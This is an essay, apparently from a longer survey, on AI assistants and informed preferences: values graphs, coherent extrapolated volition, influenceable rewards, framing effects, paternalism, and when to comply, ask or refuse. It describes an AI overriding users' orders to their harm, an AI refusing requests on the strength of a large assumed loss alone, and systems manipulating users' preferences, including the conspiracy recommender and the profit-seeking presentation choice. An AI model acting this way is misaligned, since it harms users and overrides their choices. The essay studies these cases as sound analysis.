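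The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them, to find the values that people considered wisest. Suppose people judge that giving the girl support is wiser than giving her rules, and that helping her think for herself is wiser than giving her support. Each judgment is drawn as an arrow to the wiser value. Support and independent thought each have one arrow pointing to them, so they tie on a simple count. In PageRank, an arrow counts for more when it comes from a value that ranks highly. With the usual settings, independent thought scores 0.47, support 0.34 and rules 0.18.

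The researchers hoped this would bring out relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand. They found 60 conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more judgements, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The rise is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

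About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. This approval matters for public acceptance of the result, but it doesn't show that the favoured values are wiser.

The stories are a bigger worry. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally convincing story for the reverse change and showing it to other participants. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

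The graph also describes what a group thinks is wise in a type of situation, which may not be what this particular girl would want if she knew more. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, leaving that for later work, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot using it would serve anyone better.

### Predicting an informed judgement

An AI agent that makes hundreds of small decisions a day can't brief its user on each one. It could instead predict from the user's known views what they would say if they had the missing facts. Edelman and colleagues discuss a similar idea for government, in which an AI regulator acts quickly by guessing what the population would approve. They object that nobody could hold such a system accountable, and that the approach assumes people's preferences stay the same when circumstances change.

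To test such a prediction, we need people who have received the information. Researchers could give a model the first survey from a deliberative poll, along with the briefing papers, and have it predict each participant's answers in the second survey. The experiments described earlier don't do this, because Ellis and Huang's agents predicted the choices of people who had learned nothing new about their options, and Fulay and colleagues' trustees voted for people who didn't exist.

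The results would need careful reading because many people won't change their minds. Suppose 80 out of 100 participants keep their original view. A model that predicts no change for anyone will be right 80% of the time, but it won't help us identify who changes. Another model might identify 10 of the 20 people who changed but wrongly predict a change for 10 of the others. It would also be right 80% of the time and would predict the correct number of changes, but half of those predicted changes would be for the wrong people.

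A model might also attribute its own opinions to the informed person, as Fulay and colleagues' trustees may have done. A model that favours a carbon tax may expect informed people to favour it too, and the user's past statements can't show whether that expectation is right.

Telling the person the facts, when practical, is better than predicting what they would want, partly because they can reply. The woman in Oslo might say that she has read about the danger to the beetle, and that the scheme's managers have already moved a colony to another island.

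### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the basic idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He chooses box A, but his "volition" is for box B because the diamond is there. A helper who knows this should give him box B. Predicting what Fred would want if informed is easy here because the helper knows his aim and Fred lacks only one fact.

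Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* summarises it, an extremely advanced AI would do what existing people would want it to do under these conditions:

- They knew everything the AI knew.
- They could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments.
- They knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control.

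The AI would act on the results only where most people, improved in this way, would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. Yudkowsky's own definition also includes what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were", so the calculation includes our preferences about our preferences.

The philosophical objections to full information apply fully here, since nobody has ever been in anything like this state. The AI's answer would also be very hard to check, because nobody can confirm what they would want after considering every argument the way Fred can confirm that the diamond is in box B by opening it. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the proposal treats people as black boxes, and prefer a target that people can inspect. The condition about self-control also seems to favor what the man wants in the morning over what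 he wants at midnight.

Arbital presents the proposal as something to attempt only if the designers are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, so it is no use for deciding what a chatbot should say today. But if the ideal it describes makes sense, more modest methods could be approximating it.

### When informing people also influences them

A system that gives people information also influences what they want, so it doesn't simply reveal informed preferences that already existed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects the mathematics of alignment.

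In the standard model, one reward function evaluates everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the AI's action a can change both the world s and the state of mind:

$$R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

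The first expression is the value that a person in state of mind θ gives to a step. The second is the probability of the next world and the next state of mind, given the present ones and what the AI does. The same step can now have several values, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives each showing a value of −100. But one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and then he values each further showing at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. Take doing nothing as worth 0 to him in his natural state, and suppose the AI has ten steps:

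| Whose judgement counts | Always show | Never show | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 | Shows him conspiracies |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 | Shows him conspiracies |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the first row, because they count clicks as they happen. Standard RLHF is more like the second, because people judge an answer after reading it. A hindsight rating takes into account what people learn later, but if the AI has changed what they want, the rating will reflect that change too.

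Using Bob's initial judgement seems safer, but it would also prevent good changes. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the AI, it would keep him that way, even if he later had a moment of doubt. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

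Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. Designers could choose one state of mind as the right one, which is how Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition, but they would have to justify the choice. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it also prevents the AI from acting at all, because he and his influenced self disagree about everything it can do.

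The model also doesn't separate education from manipulation. Suppose a heavy drinker hates hearing about the damage to his liver, but after one frank talk he wants to hear more. His rewards could be the same as Bob's, yet most of us would want a doctor to have that talk with him. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. We approve of the doctor because what she says is true and the drinker needs to know it, but the rewards don't include either fact.

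### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should concern themselves with the path by which a person's preferences change, as well as with whether the AI satisfies them. An AI would still try to improve the person's life, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI doesn't create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values |
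| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't reject what happened when they look back on it |
| Bounded influence | The AI doesn't shift preferences too far or too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | The AI doesn't make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open |

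These conditions work better together than separately. Bob, once converted, might endorse everything the AI had done, which would satisfy the condition of reflective endorsement. But the AI would have made his beliefs less accurate and changed his preferences sharply, so it would violate two other conditions. The drinker's doctor, by contrast, makes the drinker's beliefs more accurate.

Inner coherence is also not enough without the other conditions. A smoker who wants to quit could resolve his inner conflict by quitting or by no longer caring about his health, and a measure of conflict alone would score the two equally.

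The limit on influence compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with their expected preferences under some baseline, such as no intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the rule is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t$$

where B is a total budget and δ_max is the largest shift allowed at any time.

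This could penalise honesty. Suppose the AI tells the woman in Oslo that the scheme will kill her beetle, and her support for the scheme falls from 1 to 0 and stays there. Over 30 days, that uses 30 units of the budget. A misleading advertisement that moved her support by 0.1 for one day would use only 0.1 units. The AI's true statement would also be more likely to exceed the limit on sudden shifts.

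Designers could avoid this by treating her wish for the beetle to survive as the preference and her view of the scheme as a consequence of her beliefs. The report would then change her beliefs but not her preference. Kanwal and Tran do represent beliefs and preferences separately, but they count practical goals as preferences, and supporting the scheme looks like a practical goal. Designers could also change the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the baseline in education, and an honest friend would be a suitable one here. A friend who knew about the beetle would have told her, so the AI would use none of its budget by telling her too.

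They leave these decisions open, along with how to measure conflict, influence and error, and how much of each to allow. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing path is itself harmful, as with addiction. The proposal therefore lists things to measure and limit, but an engineer could not yet build it. It still sets a stricter standard than a satisfaction score does, and a developer could start with a simple version of epistemic integrity by testing whether users' beliefs are more accurate after talking to an assistant.

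### When fair presentations lead to different answers

An AI that never says anything false can still steer people by choosing which truths to tell, and when. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Both descriptions are true and contain the same information. People's answers also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, so asking about a preference can help to shape it.

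The order of the arguments can matter too. Suppose a woman is undecided about an operation and hears one argument for it and one against, each with a strength of 4. She gives only half weight to an argument against the side she already leans towards. She ends up in favour (4 − 2 = 2) if she hears the argument for the operation first, and opposed (−4 + 2 = −2) if she hears the argument against it first.

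We could call her half-weighting a bias and define her informed preference as what she would want without it. Both orders would then leave her undecided. But this solution isn't always available. Imagine a baker of sixty who could keep his shop or retire to look after his grandchildren, and who tries each for three months before deciding. If he starts with the grandchildren, he becomes devoted to them and finds the shop dull when he returns. If he starts with the shop, he takes on an apprentice and wants to see her trained. He makes no mistake in either case, and both orders are fair ways to find out what he wants.

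In that case, there is no single answer to what he would want after reflection. We could say that someone has an informed preference for one option over another only if they would prefer it after every fair presentation. The woman in Oslo plausibly has an informed preference against a scheme that kills her beetle, because it is hard to think of a fair presentation that would leave her in favour. The baker has no informed preference between the shop and the grandchildren, though he may well have an informed preference for either over bankruptcy.

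Suppose nine fair presentations would lead a user to choose one product and a tenth would lead them to choose another. A system that earns more from the second product can learn during training to use the tenth presentation every time. It could do this without lying, and the user might still end up better informed than before. A developer could reduce this risk by randomizing the order of the arguments or by letting the user decide what to hear about first.

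### Improving a preference without a complete ideal

Informed preferences are still useful despite these problems. We can know that the man with the bottle should be told it contains petrol without knowing what he would want after considering every argument. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, similarly hold that people can recognise a change in their values as a gain in wisdom by comparing the old value with the new one, without appealing to an ultimate standard. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone torn between honesty and tact, who might come to see respect for the listener as the reason for both and use it to decide which should give way.

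Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic. People have no complete theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing, yet they usually manage to help each other in ways they find acceptable. An AI assistant might be able to do the same.

This reply works best when other people can check the improvement. For example, whether the bottle contains petrol doesn't depend on how the man feels afterwards. But Bob might feel wiser because he thinks each conspiracy video filled a gap in the one before, so feeling wiser isn't enough to show that he is.

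Partial information can also make a choice worse when it corrects only one of two errors that had cancelled out. Suppose a smoker thinks the harm from lung cancer is 30 units, when for him it is 15, and doesn't know that smoking also causes heart disease, which adds 20. He believes the total harm is 30, close to the true 35. If an assistant corrects only his belief about cancer, his estimate falls to 15 and he may smoke more. To prevent this, the assistant needs to tell him about heart disease too, but it doesn't need to make him fully informed.

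## When an assistant should question or refuse a request for the user's own good

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn the man, the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the official should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

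The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished two views that this example can support. Soft paternalism allows people to interfere with a harmful choice if the chooser isn't acting voluntarily, or to delay the choice while they find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows them to override a choice that is informed and voluntary. Feinberg defended only the soft kind.

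Someone with an ill-informed preference is like the man in Mill's example who starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. A man who mistakes petrol for gin doesn't want to drink petrol, so telling him what is in the bottle doesn't restrict his freedom. Mill's official had no time to warn the man at the bridge, but an AI assistant usually has time to warn the user. Not every false belief calls for a warning, though. If a man orders an Italian wine thinking it is French, but would have ordered it anyway, his mistake gives nobody a reason to interfere.

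Short-sighted preferences are harder to classify. The man who wants another episode at midnight knows how he will feel in the morning, so refusing him looks like hard paternalism. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree and required more of it when a choice was riskier or harder to undo. By that standard, the man's choice to watch another episode is voluntary enough to respect. But if he asked the assistant at midnight to cash in his pension and bet it on a horse, it would be reasonable to make him wait until morning, even if he was no more impatient than when he asked for the episode.

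It also matters whether he asked for help beforehand. If he told the assistant at breakfast to refuse him at midnight, refusing wouldn't impose someone else's idea of what is good for him, though it would still override what he wants at midnight.

### Comply, ask or refuse

Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to book a flight with a long layover, and the agent can't tell whether she knows that the airline won't pay for a hotel. The booking is worth 10 to her if she knows and −30 if she doesn't. Refusing is worth 0. Asking costs 1, because it takes up her time, but it reveals whether she knows, and if she doesn't, she drops the request. Write p for the chance that she is mistaken. The expected values are

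$$\text{comply: } 10(1-p)-30p=10-40p \qquad \text{ask: } 10(1-p)-1=9-10p$$

| Chance that she is mistaken | Comply | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | −28 | −0.5 | 0 |

Asking is better than complying when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 30. Refusing without asking is best only when that chance exceeds 90%, and even this overstates the case for refusing, because a traveller who learns the truth may request a better flight. If that flight is also worth 10 to her, asking is worth 9 however likely the mistake is.

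The threshold of 1 in 30 is the loss from asking the question divided by the loss it could prevent. If a mistake would mean a loss of only 3 for her, the agent should book without asking unless the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 3.

The burden of asking also adds up. If an agent handles 100 requests, each with a 1% chance of a mistake, asking about all of them loses 100 in total and prevents, on average, one loss of 30. People who get too many questions may also stop reading them. Suppose the traveller reads one question in five and says yes to the rest. Asking is then better than complying only if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 6. At 20%, asking is worth 2.2 and complying is worth 2.

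The agent may be the one who is mistaken. If the airline started offering free hotel rooms last week, the traveller is right and the agent's information is out of date. Suppose that when she is right, the agent's question leads her to give up the booking one time in four. The chance that she is mistaken must then be above about 11%, rather than 3%, for asking to be better than complying. The agent can reduce this danger by giving its evidence. If it tells her that it found no hotel offer on the airline's website, she can reply that she has an email confirming one.

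Refusing gives her no such opportunity. An agent that is 95% sure she is mistaken will calculate that it should refuse. But if people are mistaken in only half of the cases where the agent is this sure, asking would have been worth 4 and refusing nothing.

Sometimes asking the user a question doesn't reduce the risk enough. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she is mistaken, and a question uncovers nine mistakes in ten. If she says she understands and wants to go ahead, there is still a 2.4% chance that she is mistaken. If the possible loss is 30, complying is worth about 9, so the assistant should comply. If the possible loss is 3,000, complying is worth about −63, so it should refuse or wait. A soft paternalist has the same reason for refusing to help the father in Overvold's example kill himself to pay for his sons' education. He may sound calm and well informed, but nobody can tell for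 certain from a conversation that he isn't in despair, and his death would be irreversible.

A developer could abuse this reasoning to justify refusing any dangerous request, simply by assuming a large enough loss. A mountaineer could die, but her years of training are strong evidence that she knows the risk. Before refusing, an assistant should have some evidence that the user is making a mistake, beyond how bad the outcome could be.

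The calculation also assumes that the request is worth 10 to an informed user. For some requests, a hard paternalist would assign a negative value even when the user is informed. Asking would then be pointless, because refusing would be best whatever she answered.

Refusing to help is usually milder than seizing someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, because the user can still act without the assistant. But if the assistant controls the user's bank account and she has no other quick way to pay, refusing comes close to stopping her.

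### A robot that can disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can't ask questions. At each step, a human gives it an order, and it either obeys or does something else. The paper's example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

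In their model, the human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order by chance. The robot doesn't know what she wants and has to learn it from her orders. The value of an action a is

$$R(a)=\theta\cdot\phi(a)$$

where φ(a) lists the action's features and θ lists how much the human cares about each. If the robot fetches lunch, the features might be a dish's price and how spicy it is. After watching a man avoid chilli for a year, the robot could treat an order for the hottest curry on the menu as a slip.

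Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot averages its beliefs about θ and picks the action that is best under that average. It never does worse in expectation than a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless the human never makes mistakes. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for the human. People who make more mistakes can eventually gain more from such a robot, but it learns from them more slowly.

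These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. Suppose its model includes price and spiciness but not nuts, and the man is allergic to nuts. He can choose between two equally mild dishes. Each pound he spends lowers his utility by 1, and eating nuts lowers it by 20.

| Dish | Price | Contains nuts | Robot's estimate of its value | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | £8 | Yes | −8 | −28 |
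| Curry | £10 | No | −10 | −10 |

He orders the curry. The robot concludes that he overlooked the cheaper dish and brings the noodles. It expects this to make him better off by 2, but it makes him worse off by 18.

In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Developers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

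A crude model of people's preferences can even lead a robot to override an ordinary request. If the robot assumes that people want either as much coffee as possible or as little as possible, it will never conclude that a medium cup is the best choice, so it will bring a small or a large when someone orders a medium.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect such problems. It obeys the first few orders, for example ten, and checks whether each one, taken alone, could be the best choice for someone with some set of tastes. A single order is usually easy to explain this way, so if the robot often fails, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

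The simulated humans made only random mistakes, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't behave this way. The check wouldn't help the smoker who wishes he could quit, because the robot can easily explain his orders as a love of smoking. So the argument for disobeying applies much more to orders that are out of character than to habits a person regrets.

Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience for now. An assistant that can talk can also question a request, which is better than obeying blindly or disobeying silently. If the lunch robot had asked whether the man would like the cheaper noodles, he could have told it about his allergy.

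### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies that build assistants have written rules for these situations. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, first published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the changes and quotes the main passages.

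| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate wishes | Interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally | Follow both the letter and the spirit of a request |
| Deeper goals | Look for the aim behind the request | Consider how the user might respond to new information or more time to think |
| Wellbeing | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing | Attend to the circumstances of the people affected |
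| Autonomy | Voice concerns, but respect the user's decisions about their own life | Help the user reflect, but don't decide for them |

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree about how an assistant should handle ill-informed requests. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concerns and then try to fix it the programmer's way. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This limit applies however accurately an assistant can estimate the user's informed preferences.

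Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on wellbeing. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and to avoid encouraging people to rely on it unless they would endorse this on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's version of "care" as attending to the circumstances of those affected, following relevant norms and doing reliable work. Anthropic's wording gives an assistant more reason to bring up a user's late nights without being asked, so the assistant could also annoy users more often.

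Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes OpenAI's rule for users who ask for help with their own impulses. If a user tells ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking, since the earlier instruction was about impulses. Under this rule, the model asks rarely, and it asks when a mistake is likely.

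Thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. This seems right for someone who knows they will always say yes to a single question. A restriction with no exceptions would be dangerous, though, because a diabetic who had banned sweets might urgently need sugar. A user could instead choose an hour's delay, with an exception for emergencies.

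In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before ordering, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Thezvi finds this odd, because pad Thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. The request is some evidence that the user has outgrown the allergy or is ordering for a friend. But a question takes seconds and an allergic reaction can kill, so asking would be worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake were very small. Thezvi's broader and more serious complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

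OpenAI is stricter when a model acts for someone. Clubic reports that before booking a business trip to London, the model must propose limits, such as a $4,000 budget, and must not exceed them even if doing so would serve the user's interests. This rules out some helpful acts, but the user doesn't have to trust the model's judgment of those interests.

All these rules describe what the companies want their models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The companies also can't rely on users' ratings to show when a model should have spoken up, because users rate some risky conversations higher than average.

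### A good assistant or a flourishing user

Both companies ask their models to weigh what users want against other considerations. Some researchers would go further and replace preferences as the target.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant can't be aligned to preferences, because preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. They propose holding such an assistant to the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job to the standards of that job. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, and nobody would have to align a single AI with the preferences of all humanity.

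A role helps to settle which of a user's mistakes the assistant should address. A pharmacist should ask what other medicines a customer takes before handing over a new one, but she shouldn't comment on the chocolate in his basket. Likewise, an assistant that manages a pension should question a sudden withdrawal but needn't comment on how late its user stays up. This works well for jobs with long traditions, but people have had far less time to agree on what makes a good general-purpose assistant, which may deal with the same user's pension, marriage and insomnia.

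Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues propose human flourishing as a target alongside safety in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They compare current alignment research to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness and couldn't explain from that alone what a good life is. An AI system can avoid every prohibited kind of harm and still flatter its users or waste their time. They describe flourishing as including health, life satisfaction, purpose, good character and close relationships. They think training towards it might prevent faults such as sycophancy, but so far they support this mainly by analogy with research in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms.

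One objection to both targets is that someone has to decide what is good for the user. Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad that would give her life more purpose but take her away from her closest friends. A list of the parts of flourishing doesn't determine how much weight each should get. If the developer sets the weights, the assistant will push all its users towards the developer's idea of a good life.

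Laukkonen and colleagues recognise this danger and distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else defines or enforces the goals. People could also choose a system that just follows instructions. On this view, an assistant may remind a smoker of his plan to quit if he asked for reminders, but it may not decide for him that he should quit.

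Letting the smoker choose the system is a good answer to the charge of hard paternalism, but his choice is itself a preference, and it may be as ill-informed or short-sighted as any other. He might choose an obedient assistant late at night and a strict one the next morning. Many people will also never change the settings, so whoever sets the default will decide how strict their assistant is.

Negotiated standards face a similar difficulty, because the people who agree on them may not share a particular user's values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some rules where they didn't. That is better than consulting nobody, but it does little for a user who sides with the minority. A writer for Lawfare objects that Anthropic's constitution reflects a distinctively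 Western choice to put the autonomous individual at the centre of moral concern. If a man thinks his parents should have a say in whom he marries, an assistant may still treat the decision as his alone.

A developer can't avoid the objection by going back to preferences, because someone still has to decide which preferences count as informed, and whether what a person wants at breakfast should prevail over what they want at midnight. But the objection is weaker against asking than against refusing. An assistant that tells a man his bottle contains petrol assumes only that he would want to know. If he replies that he knows and wants petrol for his lawnmower, the assistant has no reason to refuse. Refusing a request from someone who knows the facts and has had time to think would require a view about how that person ought to live.
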